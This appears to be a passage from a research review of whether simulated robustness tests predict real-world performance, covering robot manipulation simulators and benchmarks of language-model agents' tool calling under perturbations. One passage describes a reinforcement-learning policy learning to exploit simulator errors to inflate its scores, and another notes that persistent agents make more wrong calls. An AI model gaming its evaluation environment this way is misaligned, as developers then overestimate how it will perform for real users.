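| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 (0.188) | 0.8 (0.016) | 1.0 (0.000) | 0.5 (0.035) | 0.575 (0.060) |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 (0.102) | 0.3 (0.056) | 0.2 (0.226) | not available | 0.400 (0.128) |
| REALM | 0.6 (0.046) | 0.9 (0.008) | 0.6 (0.042) | 0.7 (0.023) | 0.700 (0.030) |

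REALM agreed best with the real results on average, but no kind of perturbation gave good agreement in all three simulators. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly when the instructions changed, but was unrelated to it under vision perturbations. The comparison is slightly uneven because SIMPLER lacked two of the nine tasks.

As with the five invented agents earlier, only a perfect ranking would be statistically significant, and only one of the 11 comparisons produced one. The real rankings are also uncertain. Each policy had about 45 real trials per kind of perturbation, which gives a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points on its success rate. Under layout changes, REALM's ranking differed from the real one only in the order of π0 and GR00T N1.7. The MMRV of 0.008 implies a real difference of about 2 points between them, or roughly one success in 45 trials,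 so REALM's order may be correct.

If a simulated perturbation measures robustness to that kind of change, it should predict the real ranking under the same perturbation better than the real rankings under other perturbations. The published rankings show this advantage only in SIMPLER, where the average rank correlation is 0.40 when the simulated and real perturbations match and 0.25 when they do not. The averages are almost equal in REALM (0.70 matched, 0.69 mismatched), and the mismatched pairs agree slightly better in VLA-Arena (0.58 matched, 0.67 mismatched).

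With so few policies, these differences could easily be due to chance. But the simulated results seem mostly to reflect which policies were better in general, rather than which were robust to a particular change. Real tests under different perturbations also predicted one another about as well as REALM predicted real results. Their average rank correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.2 between vision and language to 0.9 between layout and language.

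### Which perturbations do the most damage

A simulator could also help by showing which kinds of change a policy handles worst. The researchers measured this with a normalised sensitivity. If S_d is a policy's success rate under perturbation d, and S_max and S_min are its highest and lowest success rates over all the perturbations, then

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min).

The least damaging perturbation for each policy scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

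| Perturbation | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Language | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | not available |

Unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most on real robots, and only REALM reproduced the full ranking of changes by severity. A developer using VLA-Arena would have concluded that moving the objects had the largest effect, and might have worked on the wrong weakness.

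REALM's sensitivities had a Pearson correlation of 0.875 with those measured on real robots, but much of this comes from the normalisation, which sets each policy's least damaging perturbation to 0 and its most damaging to 1. In both REALM and reality, visual perturbations were the least damaging for all or nearly all the policies, and unfamiliar objects were the most damaging for every policy. About half the points in the correlation therefore lie at (0, 0) or (1, 1). Even if the remaining values were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected correlation would be about 0.75.

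Normalised sensitivity also does not show how much performance a policy loses. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time under its easiest perturbation and 10% under its hardest, the two perturbations get sensitivities of 0 and 1, as they would if the success rates were 50% and 48%. The measure can help a developer decide what to fix, but not whether a robot is safe to deploy.

### What improved the agreement

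The researchers improved the agreement by collecting a small number of demonstrations for each task in the REALM simulator and training the policies further on them.

| Measure | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of policies | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Pearson correlation of sensitivities | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| Average error in sensitivity | 0.110 | 0.041 |

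A policy that has never seen simulated images may fail in a simulator because the images look unfamiliar, even if it would do the task well in reality. A little extra training on simulated images partly corrects for this. The training was not meant to raise scores, and some π models became worse at stacking cubes after it.

Training on five demonstrations per task improved the match between simulated and real sensitivities on several measures, and ten gave the best match overall. With 20, the match was worse than before any extra training. The researchers attribute this mainly to overfitting, which made the policies less sensitive to perturbations such as reworded instructions. They also chose ten using the same real results they were trying to predict, so the improvement might be smaller with other policies or tasks.

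It also mattered what the perturbation changed. REALM's original layout test changed only the objects around the target object, so a policy could pass by repeating a memorised movement, much as an agent can cope with sticky actions in a maze it has memorised. The researchers changed the test so that the target object moved as well.

*Practical Recipe* also tests whether the simulators' results differed from real results simply because the objects were different. Replacing the banana in one REALM task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber changed the success rates but not the ranking of the policies. The paper concludes that the simulator's realism matters more than matching the objects exactly. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from a single task and all the objects are long and easy to grasp in a similar way.

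### Correlations across policies and across tasks

In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement between simulation and reality. They built more than 230,000 indoor scenes and tested policies on tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers. For picking, simulated and real scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. The real scores came from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test the same policies on their own robots.

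Each point in this correlation is a policy, so the result is directly relevant to choosing between policies. Without ties, a rank correlation of 0.98 requires at least eight policies. With eight, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation would be about 0.79 to 0.99. The policies also span several generations of models, and their wide range of ability may have raised the correlation. For opening and closing, the correlations were positive but much less certain because there were fewer real trials.

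The correlation of 0.96 applies to scores under standard conditions, not to robustness. Kim and colleagues tested the policies under disturbances only in simulation. Covering the wrist camera cut π0.5's success rate to 2%, while changing the brightness of the lights had little effect. π0 and π0.5 were within 1 percentage point of each other when the instructions used verbs common in their training data, but 14 points apart with other wording. A simulator that ranks policies well with one set of instructions may therefore mislead about how far apart they are with another.

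In *X2Real Technical Report*, the robot maker X Square Robot (2026) reports a linear correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores on its own 44-task benchmark. This figure looks similar to the one from MolmoSpaces, but it comes from a single model trained only on real data, so the correlation must be across tasks rather than policies. It measures whether the tasks that are hard for that model in simulation are also hard for it in reality.

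Perfect correlations across tasks are compatible with choosing the wrong policy, as this invented example shows:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P, simulation | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Policy P, reality | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Policy Q, simulation | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Policy Q, reality | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

For each policy, the correlation between simulation and reality across the tasks is exactly 1. But Q scores higher in simulation even though P is better on every real task. Some tasks are often harder than others for any robot, so a correlation across tasks can be high even if the simulator gives no information about which policy is better.

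*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that builds a simulated copy of a real scene from a single video. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, with no extra training in the simulator, simulated and real success had an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. Under the same conditions, the correlation for an earlier system, PolaRiS, was more than 0.59 lower, or below about 0.32. Yet Kim and colleagues report that PolaRiS showed a strong correlation with reality, and note that it relies on training with simulated data. Agreement between simulated and real results under one testing procedure may therefore not hold under another.

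### Learning from demonstrations

Most of this evidence does not come from reinforcement learning. The π and GR00T models learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. X Square Robot and Ranawaka et al. also supply demonstrations as training data. Of the policies discussed here, only those that controlled the robot finger in 2021 learned by trial and error.

This matters because the π models were trained mostly on real robots, whereas policies trained by reinforcement learning have typically been trained only in simulation. The simulator is therefore the unfamiliar environment for the π models, and their tests on real robots may be fairly close to their training. A reinforcement learning policy is usually in unfamiliar conditions when it is run on a real robot.

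Such a policy can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. For example, if simulated fingers grip a little too firmly, the policy may learn a grasp that works only with that extra grip. This would raise its score in simulation, even under perturbations that leave the error in place, but not in reality. A policy trained on real demonstrations has had no chance to learn to exploit the error, so its simulated score is more trustworthy. The loss of agreement after 20 simulated demonstrations suggests that even limited training in a simulator can make its scores less useful. The correlations found for imitation learning may therefore be higher than those for reinforcement learning.

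The finger experiments show that simulated robustness can still predict real performance after reinforcement learning, but they used a small robot and simple tasks. They also varied colour and shape, whereas tests of simulated walking robots usually vary mass and friction.

### Rankings, success rates and new tasks

A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still not predict how often any of them will succeed. MMRV and rank correlation use only the order of the simulated scores, and Pearson correlation stays the same if the simulator halves every score or adds ten points to each. In MolmoSpaces, the real and simulated scores also measure slightly different things, since the real tests gave partial credit and the simulated ones counted only complete successes.

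A tester can predict real success rates by running some policies in both simulation and reality, fitting a line to the results and using it to convert new simulated scores. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the correlation between simulated and real scores. Suppose real success rates vary between policies with a standard deviation of 20 points. With a correlation of 0.96, about 95% of predictions would fall within 11 points of the real rate, even if the fitted line were exactly right. With a correlation of 0.84, the margin would be 21 points. The 11-point margin would be narrow enough to discard weak policies, but neither margin would be narrow enough to show that a robot succeeds 95% of the time rather than 90%.

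Gains may also be larger in simulation than in reality. Ranawaka and colleagues trained general-purpose policies further on simulated data from several tasks, which raised success by up to 31% in simulation and up to 18% on real robots. These maximum gains may not come from the same task.

Predicting performance on tasks missing from both tests is harder still. After that training, the policies succeeded 29% of the time on real tasks that the training had not included. This measures generalisation directly, but it does not show that a simulated score could have predicted the result. In X2Real's simulated tests, the best policy succeeded 53.9% of the time under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones, so the first score would have overestimated the second by 19.6 percentage points.

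The correlations between simulation and reality compare scores on the same kinds of task, so they do not establish that the agreement extends to other kinds. In VLA-Arena, for example, the simulated ranking of policies matched the real one perfectly when instructions were reworded, but was of no use when lighting and blur changed. A team that had checked only reworded instructions would have wrongly trusted the simulated ranking under those visual changes. A direct test would fit the relationship between simulated and real scores on some tasks and perturbations, then use it to predict the real scores on the rest.

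## Language-model agents with altered tools and rules

A language model can also act by calling software tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a bank's payment service. A tool call is text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, for example `country_info.capital` with "Brazil" as the country. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. By then the model has already learned from a vast body of text, which makes it harder to tell which environments are new to it.

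### Tool use as a decision process

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use as a partially observable MDP. The hidden state includes what the user wants, the code behind each tool and whether each service is working. The agent observes only the text of the conversation, a list of tools with their descriptions, and the results of earlier calls. Its action is the next tool call. The environment runs the tool, which may change the state, and returns a result or an error. The reward typically depends on whether the call was correct. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next call given the conversation so far.

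Many of these agents train with an algorithm called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt i, with reward R_i, receives the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

calculated over the group of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is about 1.7 and each failure's is about −0.6. If all four fail, they have the same reward and the agent learns nothing from the task.

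### New rules and new images

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The experiments use an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model must use the numbers on four cards, each exactly once, to write an equation that equals 24. In the navigation task, V-IRL, it follows written directions through a simulation of real city streets.

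The experiments changed the rules and the images separately. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, while in the rule test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. For navigation, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with turns such as "slightly left". The prompt stated the rule in each case. The image tests kept the same rules but changed what the model saw. A model trained on black suits was tested on red ones, and a model trained on routes in New York was tested on routes in cities around the world.

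Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of computing in the rule tests. These are the scores in per cent:

| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
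| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Every score rose with reinforcement learning and fell with SFT. But "generalizes" in the title means only that scores improved, and after reinforcement learning the model still failed on about 85% of hands with the new card values. The decline after SFT in new cities may be only one route, since the three scores in that row match 3, 14 and 2 successes if the test had 18 routes.

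The gain from reinforcement learning when the cards' colour changed was a poor guide to the size of the gain under new rules. With cards shown as images, reinforcement learning added 17.6 points when the colour changed but 3.0 when the values changed. The reason may be the same as in CoinRun. Because face cards always counted as 10 in training, a model that follows the stated rule and a model that always uses 10 give the same answers there. Their answers differ when the rule changes, but not when only the colour does. The rule change is also a fair test by Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality, because a single policy that reads the prompt can be optimal under both rules.

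The results also depend on the training procedure. After each answer, the model received feedback from a checking program and could try again. With ten checks, reinforcement learning improved the score on new card values by 5.99 points, but with one check it added only 0.48. Reinforcement learning failed entirely without some SFT first, because the untrained model gave rambling answers that produced no useful reward. It also could not restore performance under new rules after too much SFT.

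Later studies dispute the contrast between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reproduces the original result but finds that SFT first improves performance under new conditions and then reduces it. Reinforcement learning recovers much of this loss, but the resulting model barely beats the best earlier SFT checkpoint. However, finding that checkpoint requires scores under the new conditions, which developers don't have for an unseen environment.

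Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the prompts during SFT so that the model could no longer ignore the instructions, and added written reasoning to the example answers. With both changes, SFT matched or surpassed reinforcement learning on their tests, which included new instructions and harder puzzles. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

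*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on a simple, shallow model. If each problem has K possible solution methods, SFT generalises to new problems that need methods with a training probability of at least 1/log K. Reinforcement learning generalises to any mixture of methods because it learns a more balanced distribution over them. Since probabilities sum to 1, at most log K methods can reach the SFT threshold, which means four methods when K is 100. This condition is strict, but it depends on the coverage of the training data, which a developer can change without changing the algorithm.

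### What counts as unseen after pretraining

In the Procgen experiments, agents began with random weights, and researchers knew every level the agents had trained on. A language model, by contrast, is first pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection. Card games that aim for 24 commonly count a jack as 11, so that text may well have included the "unseen" rule in GeneralPoints, even though the later training did not.

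Researchers often cannot check whether a model's pretraining data covered a test environment, because developers rarely publish all of that data. Even if they did, searching it for exact copies of the test would not be enough, since a model could learn an environment's rules from its source code, a research paper or a forum discussion. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how agents learn in unfamiliar environments, raises this problem about existing benchmarks, many of which use familiar settings whose rules may already be in the data.

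A partial solution is to test the model before and after reinforcement learning. The difference,

J_after − J_before,

shows how much that stage of training changed performance in an environment excluded from it. But it does not show whether the model learned something new or simply became better at using what pretraining had taught it. "Held-out" therefore has a weaker meaning for these agents than for an agent trained from random weights.

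### Twenty-two changes to tool calling

AgentRobustBench tests language models on disturbed versions of 199 tasks. The tasks come from five existing benchmarks: API-Bank (74), ToolEyes (51), BFCL V3 (32), RoTBench (21) and ToolAlpaca (21). Zhou and colleagues apply 22 types of perturbation, which produce 3,522 disturbed cases in four categories:

- Observation: the text contains typing errors or different wording, such as "Find teh type of gene mutaiton".
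- Action: the list contains an extra tool, for instance one with the same name as the correct tool but the wrong arguments.
- Reward: misleading names or descriptions make it harder to choose a tool. For example, the user wants a cheap option, and the name of a wrong tool ends in "Budget" although its description gives a higher cost.
- Transition: the first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the model must make the correct call on its next turn.

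The "reward" category changes text that the agent uses to work out which tool will earn the reward, but it leaves the reward function unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of eight of them on the original tasks, followed by the drop in percentage points for each category. The last four rows show the same 3-billion-parameter model with different training.

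| Model | Original accuracy | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, no added tool training | 60.8 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Same model, SFT on original tasks | 59.8 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
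| Same model, reinforcement learning on original tasks (ToolRL) | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Same model, reinforcement learning on perturbed tasks (ToolRL-DR-Full) | 64.3 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Typing errors and different wording did little harm, while misleading descriptions and failed calls did a lot. Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool-32B had the highest original accuracy of all 21 models and also the largest drop in the reward category. With only 199 tasks, each drop has a margin of error of about 7 points.

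*ToolRobustBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with 15,456 disturbed cases, found the sharpest drops in its "observation" category. This seems to contradict the results above, but the category names are a poor guide to what each benchmark tests. ToolRobustBench's "observation" category includes changes to what the tools return, whereas AgentRobustBench puts errors returned by tools under "transition".

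*ToolRobustBench* also concludes that success on unperturbed tasks does not predict robustness, but whether it does depends on how robustness is defined. Across the 21 models in AgentRobustBench, the rank correlation between original and perturbed accuracy is about 0.8, so models that do well on the original tasks also tend to do well on the perturbed ones. Original accuracy is much less useful for predicting how far a model's score will fall.

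Some of the drops may not reflect real failures. In one task, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The perturbation adds a tool called `cou_info.cap` and makes it the only correct choice, but leaves the original tool, `country_info.capital`, in the list. ToolRL called the original tool and scored zero, though a user would probably have got the right answer. The two perturbation types that use abbreviated names in this way cause the largest drops in the reward category. Without them, o4-mini's drop in that category shrinks from 32.6 points to about 13.

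The scoring of failed calls has a similar problem. After an error message about invalid or expired credentials, a model gets credit only for immediately repeating the correct call, not for asking the user to log in. Retrying immediately is also a poor response to an error saying that the agent has made too many requests. o4-mini scored 9.5% and 7.0% on these two types of error, but between 52% and 67% on the other four. Excluding these two types would reduce its transition drop from 27.6 points to about 10. Premise 4 requires high scores to mean success at the intended task, and in these cases they may not.

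The original accuracy and the accuracies it is compared with also come from different sets of tasks. ToolEyes contributes to the original accuracy but has no cases in the action or reward categories. If its tasks are harder than the rest, the drops in those two categories will look too small. This might help explain why MUA-RL-32B apparently improved when the list contained extra tools, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tools made the correct choice clearer.

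### Training with randomised perturbations

ToolRL-DR applies domain randomisation to tool use. Zhou and colleagues kept the ToolRL procedure, which uses GRPO and rewards correctly formatted and correct tool calls, and changed only the training data. In ToolRL-DR-Full, they replaced the roughly 4,000 original examples with perturbed ones, drawn evenly from the 16 types of observation, action and reward perturbation. They left out transition errors because these occur only when a tool runs.

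This training reduced the drop in the reward category from 45.0 to 33.1 points. As with Atari agents trained against attacks, improvement on perturbations used in training is weak evidence of wider robustness. More surprisingly, the drop in the transition category shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although training had included no transition errors. Training did include action perturbations, but the drop in that category did not improve.

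The benefit for transition errors is smaller when measured against the model before any tool training. That model's accuracy dropped by 23.7 points, so ToolRL had made it less robust to failed calls, and the perturbed training mostly reversed this. After errors, the original model's accuracy was 37.1%, ToolRL's was 32.3% and ToolRL-DR-Full's was 41.2%, about four points above the original.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater persistence. After a failed call, ToolRL gave up and replied in ordinary text in about 380 cases, compared with about 240 for ToolRL-DR-Full. However, ToolRL-DR-Full made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428. In a real system, a wrong call that moves money or deletes a file could be worse than giving up. Persistence also has limits, since ToolRL's recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6% when a timeout could recur up to three times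 instead of once.

A further experiment deliberately held out reward perturbations and trained only on observation and action perturbations. Accuracy in the reward category rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when reward perturbations were included in a training set of the same size. Robustness therefore carried over to an untrained category, but the gain was only about a third as large as when training included that category.

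The test tasks were also new, at least to this stage of training, since the training examples came from other datasets and the two sets share no identifiers. Accuracy on the unperturbed test tasks therefore measures generalisation to new tasks. It hardly moved, from 63.8% to 64.3%, while accuracy on perturbed cases rose from 40.4% to 46.3%. Robustness improved here without better performance on new tasks, although all the tasks were of a similar kind and each version was trained only once.

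### How closely the perturbations match real failures

Zhou and colleagues chose perturbations linked to deployed systems, which supports Premise 2 better than choosing them for ease of programming would. They matched each of the 22 types to a public bug report or a published study, and rechecked the reports by hand. They consider the match direct for 18 types and looser for the other four.

Even some of the direct matches test a different part of the system from the one that failed. The duplicate-tool perturbation is based on a report in which two servers registered tools with the same name and the surrounding software froze. In the benchmark, the software works and the model has to choose between the two tools. The timeout perturbation comes from a report of an agent that waited forever because its software had no time limit, but the benchmark tells the model that the call has timed out.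 Real failures may not produce any such message.

A bug report also shows only that a failure has happened, not how often it happens. AgentRobustBench puts an error into every transition case to compare models under the same conditions. The resulting accuracy does not estimate how often an agent will succeed in deployment, where most calls may work normally. Zhou and colleagues do not compare their scores with failure rates in deployed systems, which would directly test how well the benchmark matches deployment.

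Real failures can also occur together. When Zhou and colleagues combined a typing error with a misleading tool, ToolRL scored 6.9%, the same as with the misleading tool alone. *ToolRobustBench* finds that, in general, performance under a mixture cannot be inferred from the more damaging of its two parts. By Premise 3, a tester would need to include the combinations that occur in deployment.

### Wholly held-out environments

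A stricter test is to train an agent in one environment and run it in others with different tasks and commands. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Their five environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows how much reinforcement learning in one environment changed the score in that environment and the average score across the other four.

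| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Large gains in the training environment brought small gains elsewhere, and sometimes losses. The size of the training gain also did not predict which agent would transfer best. The rank correlation between gains in the training environment and gains elsewhere is 0.5 for the smaller model and −0.2 for the larger one, with only five agents in each case. Training in BabyAI raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but lowered the larger model's from 28.6 to 10.3.

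Transfer looked much better on harder tasks in the same environment. The larger model's score on hard WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 after training only on easy ones. A developer who relied on that test would have greatly overestimated transfer to the other environments. The starting scores also illustrate the pretraining problem, since the larger model scored 67 in BabyAI before any reinforcement learning.

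*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. In preliminary experiments, scores rose in the training environment but fell in the held-out environments as training continued. Similarity between environments was not the main factor in transfer. The agent did better in a simulated science laboratory after training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, than after training on ALFWorld, whose household tasks look more like laboratory work.

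Agents transferred better when their training environments gave them more text to process and required more complex planning. Four environments are too few to establish this by correlation, so Liu and colleagues tested the effect of text directly. They added small amounts of irrelevant text to the agent's observations during training, without changing the task, and report that this consistently improved performance in held-out environments. In AgentRobustBench, by contrast, training with perturbations hardly changed accuracy on new undisturbed tasks.

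That finding concerns how to train an agent and does not show that a robustness score predicts how well the agent will generalise. None of the results described here covers the same set of models both under perturbation and in wholly held-out environments, so they cannot show whether the two tests rank models alike. As a first check, a researcher could take the ten agents that Xi and colleagues trained, perturb the tool descriptions, observations and responses in each agent's training environment, and compare the agents' scores there with their gains in the other four environments.
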